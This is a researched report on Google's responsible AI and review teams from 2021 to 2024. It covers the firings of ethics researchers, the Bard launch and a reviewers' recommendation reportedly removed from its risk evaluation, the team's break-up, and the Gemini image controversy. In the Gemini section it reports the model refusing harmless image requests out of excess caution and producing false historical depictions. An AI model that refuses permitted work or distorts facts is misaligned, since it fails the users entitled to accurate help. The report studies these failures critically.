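# Google's responsible AI teams from 2022 to 2024, and what became of them

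## The teams after the 2021 reorganization, and the promise to double them

From 2021 to early 2024, Google had two central teams for AI ethics. One was a research organization under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. The other, a small team under Jen Gennai, reviewed projects before launch. Both worked from Google's 2018 AI Principles, which set goals for its AI and ruled out uses such as weapons. Croak's organization came out of a public dispute over the departures of two researchers.

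Those researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the Ethical AI team, part of the Google Brain laboratory. In November 2020 a manager, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract a paper by Gebru, Mitchell and others that criticized large language models, the text-predicting systems that already powered some of Google's search results, according to Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*. By early December Gebru was out of the company. She called it a firing, and Google has insisted that it accepted a resignation. However, according to *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher’s controversial departure*, a CNN report republished by KTVZ, Gebru later wrote that nobody had told her outright that she was fired, and that Google had refused her conditions and accepted her resignation at once, citing an email she had sent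 to colleagues. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had reached internal review too late and fell below the company's bar for publication.

Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Mitchell had used software to search emails for signs of discrimination against Gebru, and Google accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. The day before the firing, Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, announced on the company's blog that Croak would lead a new center for responsible AI. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, cited an unnamed source who said Kacholia no longer oversaw the ethics researchers. But Croak reported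 to Dean, so the researchers' new manager was still under the same executive. An anonymous employee told CNN that staff had first learned of Croak's appointment from the press. Samy Bengio, the manager whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, lost the Ethical AI team in the reorganization and resigned in April.

### Who did what

Croak's organization, the Responsible AI group (formally Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology), was part of Google Research, the company's general research division, until it moved to Google DeepMind in April 2024. It published papers and built tools. Fairness Indicators, for example, helps developers evaluate whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, and Know Your Data helps them look for bias in a dataset. In the announcement, Croak also said she wanted a "critical assessment" of every AI system that Google had deployed or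 was designing. The announcement did not give her group the authority to make product teams change anything in response to those assessments.

Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, which Google had founded in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees, did the reviewing. Croak and Gennai described how their teams divided the work in a joint interview on Google's blog, *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022). The interviewer worked on Gennai's team, so this is the company's own account. Gennai's staff, who included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, wrote internal policy, ran the daily governance and carried out ethical assessments. In the interview's one worked example, researchers on Google Translate had built a dataset for studying gender bias. Gennai's reviewers checked it against the AI Principles and recommended a data card, a structured document that explains how a dataset was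 made and tested. Croak's group had designed the data card format, and one of its designers helped the Translate researchers produce theirs.

The two teams also ended up in different parts of the company. In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, a step it called "a milestone moment" in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

Other groups were separate from both. Trust and Safety, the central team that writes and enforces rules against abuse of Google's products, also tested those products for harmful output. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Croak's organization, listed other groups: product, legal and policy teams with related duties, and researchers who studied fairness in particular fields such as image recognition.

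Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) includes a diagram of how these pieces fitted together in three tiers. The lowest tier was the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy and in trust and safety. The middle tier was the review bodies, including Responsible Innovation. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives that settled the hardest cases. Croak's group is not in the diagram, and Google described it in a separate chapter on research and tools.

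The number of teams under Croak is uncertain. CNN counted ten, working on ethics, fairness and accessibility. Doshi said in 2022 that the organization had begun as five or six. Google wrote of "dozens of research and technical teams" in its 2021 progress report. The counts may differ partly because each source defined a team differently, and Doshi mentioned that the accessibility team had since moved to another part of the business. Nobody has published a list. If doubling the group was to bring it to 200 people, it had about a hundred in early 2021, which is more consistent with six or ten teams than with dozens.

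### The promise of 200

Croak made that promise on May 11, 2021, at a Wall Street Journal festival. New hires would bring the group to 200 researchers, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had committed to a bigger operating budget for the team that evaluates code and products for harm. The Journal's story, available from Kanebridge News as *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, gave the schedule as "in the coming years". Croak called the earlier exits a tragedy and gave a commercial reason for the work: "It severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way."

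Google gave no date or sum of money for the promise. A company representative had no further details on funding to give Tech Brew, whose *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) collected reactions that week. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the 2018 Google Walkout, an employee protest, said the company was offering to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". In June, members of the Ethical AI team, by then ten people within Croak's larger organization, told the news site Recode that they had been in limbo for months and seriously doubted that the company's leaders could rebuild their credibility. The Lowdown Blog (2021) reposted that report.

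A year later, the same newsletter followed up. Google declined to give a timetable, a headcount or a budget figure, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, thought the plan was closer to marketing than to reality and said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Croak said in a statement that Google was "continuing to grow" its responsible AI teams and its investment in them.

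Both statements can be true. Hanna left in February 2022, nine months after the pledge, when a promise for "the coming years" was not yet due. Croak's statement would be true even if the group had added only five people.

Google wrote in its 2021 progress report that the group "is growing to 200 experts", which describes a target. The closest figure to a headcount comes from the March 2022 interview, in which Jana put the combined size of Croak's and Gennai's teams at "more than 200 people". That total includes both reviewers and researchers and gives no split, so it cannot show whether the research group alone had reached 200, or how far it had grown from a hundred. In mid-2022, an outsider could confirm only that Google had made the promise and would not measure its progress against it.

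### The dispute over power

The people who left had bigger complaints than headcount. On February 2, 2022, Hanna and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the same team, published farewell letters. Hanna left that day and Baker at the end of the month, both to join the Distributed AI Research Institute, the nonprofit that Gebru had founded after leaving Google. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains both letters, much of which is about race and labor relations at Google. The sharpest criticism of the research itself concerned the approval of papers.

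Google researchers needed internal approval before they could publish. When Dean defended the decision on Gebru's paper, he said the review process drew on a wide range of social scientists, ethicists, policy advisers and human rights specialists. Hanna called this "laughable" and wrote that she knew it was false because she was one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff. She also cited an analysis by the Google Walkout group, which found that nearly half the papers in the system were approved within a day of the deadline. If that is right, lateness alone does not explain how Gebru's paper was treated. Hanna later told Tech Brew that the process stayed "arbitrary" under Croak, because the result could depend on the reviewer. By Hanna's account, Croak encouraged people to continue their research, but the approval process discouraged them.

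In its 2021 progress report, Google wrote that it had updated the review of research "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher left". When Tech Brew asked in June 2022 whether the process had changed, the company declined to answer. The progress report did not describe the new rules, so it does not address Hanna's objection, which was about how reviewers used their discretion.

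More staff could not have answered Baker's objection. Baker told Tech Brew that however much money the team received, "it's not changing the power dynamics at all", and that Google could fire everybody tomorrow if it wished. Baker also saw a push to keep the research away from concrete changes to products, since product teams had little incentive to change their work for ethical reasons. Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) reported that Google responded to the departures with thanks and a statement that it was "continuing to expand our work in this area".

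Blake Lemoine, then a senior software engineer in the Responsible AI group, gave the most specific account of its powers. He told Tech Brew that the organizations behind Google's products were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from the group. Search, Ads and YouTube were all outside Google Research, so Lemoine's colleagues had to persuade each product team that ethics would make its product better. If they failed, the team went ahead without them. Lemoine said that YouTube and Safe Search, whose staff hear from customers when something goes wrong, were exceptions and did seek reviews. He also thought Google was "heading in the right direction", which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as a grievance.

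On June 6, 2022, days before those remarks appeared, Lemoine announced that Google had put him on paid leave. He had been arguing that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was sentient, a claim that Gennai and another executive had rejected. Google's stated reason for the leave was a breach of confidentiality (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). Google dismissed him on July 22 (Kantrowitz, 2022, *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*) and told CNN (2022) that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

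That affair has no bearing on whether product teams had to consult the Responsible AI group, and Google's own description of its governance matches Lemoine's account. The one firm requirement in that description came from the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, who decided in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review. Those reviews were part of the separate system in which Gennai's team worked. Croak's researchers might contribute a tool or an opinion, but the decision did not give them a veto.

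Doshi defended the reorganization, telling Tech Brew that putting the teams under one set of leaders gave the work more structure, more visibility at the top of the company and more lines of communication, and let the group set a common mission. She gave the example of data cards and model cards, which report how a model performs in tests. Separate teams had developed these by hand, but a single organization could build the infrastructure to produce them more automatically across Google. Hanna replied that the group's remit had not expanded. Better communication with other teams does not in itself give a group authority over them.

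There is some evidence that the group had the kind of reach Doshi described. Croak told the Wall Street Journal festival about an algorithm that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip on a phone. Her group had helped establish that it made more errors for people with darker skin, and the developers had to deal with this before release. The group also worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, on a ten-tone scale of skin color for testing AI systems, and Google reported in 2022 that it was using the scale in its Pixel 7 phone, Photos and Image Search. These changes reached products, but they are also the kind that would be expected to succeed if Lemoine's account is right, because a heart monitor or camera that works on more people is a better product, which its makers have good reason to want. A case in which ethics conflicted with the product would be a stronger test of the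 group's power, and neither Croak nor Doshi offered one.

### The cuts of 2023

By March 2023 it was unclear whether the group was still growing. The Financial Times reported that month that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Twitter and Google had cut staff who worked on responsible AI. The evidence about Google was thin because it came from a single "person close to the company", who said that some employees with responsibilities in ethical AI oversight had lost their jobs in the wider layoffs of more than 12,000 people at Alphabet, Google's parent. The full text, in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* (2023), does not identify these employees' teams. The newspaper put the losses across all the companies "in the dozens", so the number at Google cannot have been large, though a few dozen would have been a big loss for a group of one or two hundred.

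Google would not tell the Financial Times how many of these jobs it had cut. A Google spokesperson told Bove (2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*) that the claims were "inaccurate" and that the company was "continuing to invest in these teams", but gave no headcount.

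## The Responsible Innovation team from Bard's launch to its break-up

Unlike Croak's researchers, who had to persuade product teams to listen to them, Gennai's Responsible Innovation team had a formal role in the launch process. The release of the Bard chatbot in March 2023 tested how much influence that role gave the team.

### How a review worked

An AI Principles review usually began with a request. Google wrote in a 2021 blog post that any employee, at any level, was "encouraged to apply" for one. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* used similarly optional wording, stating that a team "can request" a review before launch.

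Reviewers then rated the risk, which Google's 2022 progress report defined as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They looked at the inherent risk, or the risk without safeguards, and matched each risk to a safeguard. They also had to consider the harm of not launching. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease might work less well for some patients than for others, but holding it back would also harm patients.

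The 2022 post lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. The conditions were often documentation or more testing. For example, reviewers required the makers of a dataset of labeled photographs for fairness research to publish a data card explaining its limits. Google reported in 2021 that reviewers had decided against releasing models that generate realistic synthetic faces, because people could use them for deepfakes.

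The list had changed by the 2022 progress report. Reviewers now gave "launch guidance", which might be approval, approval with recommendations or "more holistic rework". The list does not include non-approval, though Google may not have intended it to be complete. Google added that most reviews ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

The Advanced Technology Review Council, the committee of senior executives, made the final decision on any new application that might affect several product areas. So on a product as big as a chatbot, the reviewers advised executives who also had commercial goals. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, ran its own reviews and had a stricter rule for custom AI deals. A committee of four senior executives decided on these deals, and Google wrote in 2021 that all four had to agree. The committee turned down many proposals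 for software to judge creditworthiness, and Cloud eventually paused that line of work.

It is harder to establish when a review was compulsory. The fullest outside account is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of an April 2023 Bloomberg report. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary", with a few exceptions. However, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company reviewed all its generative AI projects. Both accounts may be accurate, since Google could have widened the requirement between April and the end of the year.

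| Kind of work | Was a review compulsory? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a large language model | Yes, from 2021 | Google |
| Research on biometrics, identity features or children | Yes, by Gennai's team | Employees, in Insurance Journal |
| Google Cloud products and customer deals | Yes, by Cloud's own reviewers | Employees, in Insurance Journal |
| Research papers | Yes | Employees, in Insurance Journal |
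| Generative AI projects | All reviewed, as of the 2023 report | Google |
| Most other products and features | No | Employees, in Insurance Journal |

Bard ran on a large language model, so under the 2021 rule it needed a full review. The rule, as Google described it, did not require a favorable result.

### The code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than two weeks later, the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss Google's AI plans, and Pichai declared a "code red", which upended existing plans and sped up AI development. The New York Times reported these details in January 2023, drawing on an internal slide presentation and unnamed sources, and Khaleej Times reprinted the report.

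According to the slides, Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. It created a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. It also planned to find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a planned demonstration of Search with chatbot features. For other products, Google would only try to curb toxic, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it.

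Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and president of global affairs, took the message to the council. The global affairs division's work includes lobbying and public policy. Gennai attended the meeting and described it to her staff. The New York Times reviewed a recording of her description for a second report, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. By her account, Walker told the executives that this was "the company priority", asked what their concerns were and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

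Gennai's team had joined the Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022. That office was part of Walker's global affairs division, according to the news site BTW Media. The reviewers therefore reported up to Walker, the executive pressing for speed.

In December, three months before Bard came out, Gennai called together the review team she led and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster, Bloomberg reported. Google scored products on several measures of readiness for launch, and for some, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100 percent. Gennai said that fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99 percent: "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg did not explain what the percentages measured, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse a product at 80 percent would be. There is no public record of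 Bard's score.

Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided to call new products "experiments" because they believed the public might then forgive their shortcomings. They said safety and ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them.

In public, however, Croak and Gennai (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI*, a January 11, 2023 post on Google's blog, that minimizing AI risks was "especially urgent in 2023" and that strong governance finds and reduces those risks before launch. Later that month, Alphabet announced 12,000 layoffs. Bloomberg reported that the responsible AI team, which Google had promised in 2021 to double, lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. Bloomberg's account gives some support to the Financial Times report of cuts.

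### The Bard evaluation

Google began promoting Bard in February 2023 and asked employees to try it before the public could. One called Bard "a pathological liar", according to screenshots that Bloomberg saw. Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers on scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. One employee posted a note in an internal message group asking the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

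Gennai's team had already documented its concerns that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. In March two of the team's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its release, two people familiar with the process told the New York Times.

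Gennai then changed the document. The same two people said she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported that she "overruled" the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

Gennai told the Times by email that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch it. She also said that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms for consideration. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of those debates.

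Bloomberg based its article on internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. The Times also had internal documents and spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft combined. With that many sources, the general account of Google hurrying is fairly solid. The claim about the edited evaluation has less support. It comes from two of the Times's sources and an unstated number of Bloomberg's, who may be the same people, and neither article reproduces the document.

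Gennai did not deny in either published reply, however, that she had changed the evaluation or removed the recommendation, and her point that reviewers were not supposed to make one is a reason for removing it. The disagreement is over whether she softened the risks. The two sides could both be right, since a document can list more risks and rate each as less severe.

Her argument about procedure is harder to judge. The 2022 blog post allowed for non-approval and mentioned no exception for experiments. But Google's published process gave senior executives the final decision on a product like Bard, so sending the analysis up to them was normal. It matters what those executives read, and that is unknown. If they received only the edited version, they could not have learned from it that the two people assigned to evaluate Bard's risks thought it should not launch.

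Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The reviewers' concerns may also have influenced the product. In its 2023 progress report, Google wrote that it had tested for situations where people might mistake Bard for a human, and had limited its claims to be one. Those limits would help with the problem of emotional attachment, though Google did not say who had asked for them.

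Unlike Bard, an earlier Google chatbot called Meena, announced in 2020, was judged too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the Times. The two systems were not identical, so the comparison is loose. The reviewers' worries about false and harmful answers were not new in 2023, but Google now faced a rival chatbot with an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### More than 500 reviews

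Google wrote in the 2023 report that it had "more than doubled" its AI Principles reviews that year, to more than 500. Most dealt with putting generative AI models into products and features. That many reviews, about ten a week, was a heavy load for a team that had around 30 people at the start of 2024 and also ran training and fairness testing.

The figure implies roughly 250 reviews or fewer in 2022. Yet Google referred in its 2022 blog post to "thousands of previous AI Principles reviews" since 2019. Either the number of reviews had fallen steeply before it doubled or, more likely, Google counted different things, perhaps by including reviews done within Cloud and other divisions in only one of the totals.

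There were also more reviews than projects, because some products needed several. LaMDA, the chatbot that Lemoine believed was sentient, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported the 2023 figure as more than 500 projects, which is more than Google claimed.

More importantly, Google didn't say how many projects its reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so the 500 reviews could include many refusals or none. Google wrote that it released generative AI products to the public only after they had incorporated "recommended or conditional mitigations", so reviewers presumably won some changes. For example, they reviewed Universal Dubbing, which dubs a video into another language and alters the speaker's lips to match, but could also make convincing deepfakes. Reviewers approved it for research and education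 under strict controls after a study found that it helped people learning English, and Google then restricted it to authorized partners. In another case, Google discussed photorealistic images of people and decided to release the technology with testing and filters.

Google chose these examples, which show approval with conditions. They do not show what happened when a reviewer thought a product should not launch at all. Bard is the only product for which such an objection is publicly known. The report's case study of Bard covers testing, gradual release and feedback buttons, but does not mention the two reviewers' recommendation.

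Google also described a plan to fold its AI reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, the company-wide system for managing risk and complying with laws and standards. AI Principles work would spread across different functions, and a common pre-launch process would check early designs against the AI Principles, current and upcoming laws, and technical standards. Google's reason was the growing number of generative AI reviews, which is plausible. But ethical objections may get less attention when they are listed among many legal ones. The reported objection to Bard was that its statements were inaccurate and dangerous, which a legal compliance check might not have caught.

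### The break-up

In January 2024 Google split up the Responsible Innovation team, which had about 30 people. Gennai left her post that month, and so did Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist in AI Principles ethics. About 90 percent of the staff moved to Trust and Safety and 10 percent stayed, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, which summarized other outlets' reporting.

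Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the change brought responsible AI work into the company's established Trust and Safety program and would strengthen and expand it. Google said the team's work would continue, but Gabriel would not say how the company would manage it.

Google's claim has some merit. Trust and Safety writes and enforces rules, while most product teams could choose whether to ask Responsible Innovation for advice. The two teams also had existing ties. Both were in global affairs, and Gennai had led user research in Trust and Safety before founding her team, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The transfer, which Pichai confirmed that April, also fits the plan in the 2023 report to spread AI Principles work around the company.

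But the two teams did different jobs. Trust and Safety dealt mainly with abuse and harmful output. An AI Principles review could also consider whether Google should release a product at all and whether its benefits justified its risks. Google did not say who would consider those questions after January 2024.

"Break-up" is a more accurate term than "dissolution" because it leaves open whether the reviews continued under Trust and Safety. "Dissolution" is too strong for what happened to the staff, since no layoffs were reported, three people stayed in the original team, and most of the others kept working in the same division. It is closer to the truth for the team as a separate body, which had lost its founder, its lead ethics specialist and nine-tenths of its people. The three who remained could not have handled 500 reviews a year by themselves.

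Tangdall went to Salesforce, a business software company, to direct responsible AI products. Her conference biography, Digital Summit's *Sara Tangdall*, describes her as conducting ethics reviews of generative AI before launch, much the same job she had done at Google. Gennai did not respond to a request for comment at the time of the break-up. She later became head of risk and responsible AI at T3, according to Sessionize's *Jen Gennai*, a profile on a website where speakers supply their own details. The profile is undated, so it is unclear when she left Google or whether T3 was her next employer.

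## The Gemini image failure of February 2024

On February 1, 2024, within weeks of breaking up Gennai's team, Google enabled its Bard chatbot to make pictures, including pictures of people. SiliconANGLE's *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (2024) covered this as one of several upgrades. A week later Google renamed the chatbot Gemini, and on February 22 it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The problem was how Gemini portrayed race, a subject Croak's researchers had worked on for years. Some critics therefore blamed Google's ethics staff for the failure, while others thought Google had not listened to them enough.

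### From launch to pause

Around February 20, users of the social network X began posting pictures that Gemini had made of historical figures. In one viral post, Gemini had responded to a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father by showing a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account posted images of a Black Viking and a woman as pope. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread the pictures, and the New York Post put one on its front page, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Other users posted images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

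Nearly all the public evidence consists of screenshots like these. The Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, wrote that it could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures of soldiers. A former Google engineer complained, "It's embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist." But Gemini drew white people when a Washington Post reporter asked for, among others, a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple. Google soon admitted the problem, but it was less consistent than the complaints suggested.

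Google first responded on February 21, saying that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next morning it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people and promised an improved version (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

### How the tuning went wrong

Gemini passed image requests to Imagen 2, a separate model that turns written descriptions into images. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the image feature to avoid depicting real people or producing violent or sexually explicit pictures, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world.

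There was a good reason for the second adjustment, because image models tend to reproduce the stereotypes associated with a word. Developers train them on pictures and captions from the internet, mostly from the United States and Europe. The Washington Post had asked another company's model, Stable Diffusion XL, for images of a person receiving social services. The model drew only non-white people, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white.

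Raghavan's example of a prompt that should produce a range of people was someone walking a dog. The user has not described the person, and people of every ethnicity walk dogs. Without tuning, a model might draw much the same sort of person every time, so varying the ethnicity makes the pictures more representative.

German soldiers in 1943 were overwhelmingly white, so an ethnically varied set of pictures gives a false impression of the army. But a prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity, so a rule that varies ethnicity whenever the user leaves it out would treat the soldier like the dog walker. To handle both prompts, the system has to check whether the context, such as the date and country, already determines what the people should look like. Gemini either had no such check or had one that often failed. Raghavan named this as the first of two faults, saying that the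 tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

The second fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had become too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. He said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group. The excessive caution may explain complaints that Gemini would not draw white people on request. Raghavan did not explain why a feature only three weeks old had grown more cautious, or say whether Google had changed it after the launch.

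He also did not say what the tuning consisted of. Many outsiders inferred that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts before passing them on. Mitchell, the former co-leader of Ethical AI, suggested this to The Washington Post as one of two possibilities. "Portrait of a chef" might become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous", with the extra term perhaps chosen at random. Or the system might generate ten pictures, rank them by skin tone and display the top four. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Tom's Guide also wrote, in *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, that Gemini's core instructions probably acted as a diversity filter, but noted that Google had not confirmed it.

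The most detailed account is Mike Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear* in Pirate Wires, a publication openly hostile to Google's diversity programs. Citing unnamed people close to the project, Solana wrote that Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this model on examples from a third model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic might become requests for an Asian mechanic laughing, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Imagen 2 then drew the pictures, with safety checks before and after.

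This account is specific, matches Mitchell's first guess, and is technically plausible, since OpenAI had announced a similar system-level change to its image generator in 2022. But it doesn't easily explain why the Washington Post's reporter got images of white engineers and teachers, unless Google had already begun to alter the system by then. Neither Raghavan nor Pichai confirmed any of it.

### The harms that reviewers had in view

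Google had considered the risks of such pictures before the launch. Its 2023 progress report describes the decision to release photorealistic images of people with testing and filters. Google weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality content more easily.

The harms in that example come from a user who sets out to deceive people with a convincing fake, but in February 2024 users typed ordinary requests and the product itself introduced the falsehood. A filter for gore, nudity or a real person's face would not block a picture of a Black man in colonial dress.

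Still, one short example does not show that reviewers had never considered this kind of error. The same report lists "unfair biases and stereotypes", misinformation and "poor product experiences" among the harms that reviews assessed. Google's guidelines for generative AI also called for neutral answers based on "authoritative, consensus facts". Reviewers could have objected to a false picture of the German army on any of these grounds. Google has not published any review of the Gemini feature, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did. Google said it reviewed all its generative AI projects, which suggests that it reviewed this one, but that statement was about 2023 and the feature came out the following February.

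Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, cited the AI Principles in defending the design. He wrote on X that Google built its image tools "to reflect our global user base" as part of the Principles and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, while historical ones needed more tuning. The Principles tell Google to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, but they also commit it to making "high-quality and accurate information" available. If Krawczyk's account is right, the product team had accepted an ethical aim as its own. Lemoine had described Croak's researchers struggling to achieve this elsewhere. The team lacked a way to recognize when that aim conflicted with accuracy.

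Google had been more cautious with the first version of Imagen. In 2022 its researchers decided against a public demonstration because of concerns about misuse and "social and cultural exclusion and bias", the Associated Press reported. The 2024 tuning looks like an attempt to solve the problem of exclusion and bias so that Google could release the product.

### The dispute over who was at fault

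Many critics saw the pictures as proof that Google's employees had built their politics into the product. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, at first attributed the images to Google's fear of being accused of bias. Gemini's written answers changed his mind. For example, Gemini would not help promote meat or say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality rules for internet providers. Thompson thought the answers reflected a consistent political viewpoint, and concluded that Google should remove employees who used its products for a political program, along with the managers who let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

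The written answers suggest that the trouble went beyond one badly tuned image feature, and Raghavan's explanation does not cover them. But a consistent slant in a model's output does not show that anyone intended it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin conceded the slant in a talk in San Francisco but said the company did not know why the model "leans left in many cases" and had not meant it to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, he added that other companies' models would also give answers that seemed far left if tested deeply enough. If that is true, the slant is at least as likely to come from something common to the whole industry, such as the training data, as from the views of Google's staff.

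In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) quoted several former employees who said that Google put diversity ahead of good products. The two named critics had left in 2019 and 2023, before the feature came out, and complained mostly about hiring. Google's investment arm called the claims of one of them, Shaun Maguire, "baseless and factually inaccurate". An unnamed former Google Brain researcher made the general argument that a model reflects the people who train it, but did not identify a decision about Gemini.

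Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, brought the Responsible Innovation team into the dispute with a letter to Alphabet. In the letter, quoted in NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info on How Biden Admin*, he cited news reports that Krawczyk and Gennai had "expressed significant racial and political bias". This allegation concerns their opinions and does not show that either of them chose the tuning. Gennai had left her post as head of the team in January, before the launch.

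Solana's article is the only one of these accounts to connect a responsible AI team with the design itself. Its sources said that the "Responsible AI team" had championed the design far more than Trust and Safety, whose staff they called pragmatic. The team they meant was probably Croak's group, though Google Cloud had a team of the same name. Even if the sources are right, that does not show the team had the authority to impose the design. Solana also wrote that people throughout the product side had embraced it, and that nobody interviewed could name a person responsible for the failure.

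Mitchell disagreed with these critics. In an essay for Time that February, she wrote that Google had failed to apply the lessons of ethical AI work, and that the work itself was not to blame. She argued that developers should first list the ways people will foreseeably use a system, including misuse, and then work out what the system should do in each case. Historical pictures are an obvious use. Mitchell credited Gemini's developers with anticipating that a model might show too many white people, an easily foreseeable embarrassment for Google. But they had applied one solution to every request, without working out whether a user wanted a historical picture or a diverse one.

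This explanation fits the two prompts well, because asking for a dog walker and asking for a soldier are different uses, and the tuning treated them the same way. Mitchell also suggested that the people best at foreseeing uses, such as social scientists, had lacked power on the Gemini project. She called this "my guess", as Google had fired her three years earlier and she had no inside knowledge of the project. She also had a personal stake, having founded the Ethical AI team. Her guess is consistent with what Hanna, Baker and Lemoine had said about Google in 2022, but none of them worked there in 2024 either.

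Google's leaders mostly blamed testing. Brin said that the company had "definitely messed up" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing". Pichai told staff on February 27 that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". His memo, reproduced in full in Albergotti (2024), *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, promised structural changes, better launch processes, stronger evaluations and more red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). These promises imply that the existing launch process had not been good enough, and in April Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. Albergotti thought the episode was a technical mistake in the guardrails, made by a company that the AI race had forced to hurry.

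Insufficient testing is the best supported of these explanations because it does not depend only on the word of executives, who had good reason to prefer a technical explanation to a political one. Bloomberg's sources said that Google had added images of people only after several internal reviews, but had not tested all the ways the feature might produce unexpected results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Although no company could test every possibility, America's founders are a well-known subject, and ordinary users found the fault within three weeks.

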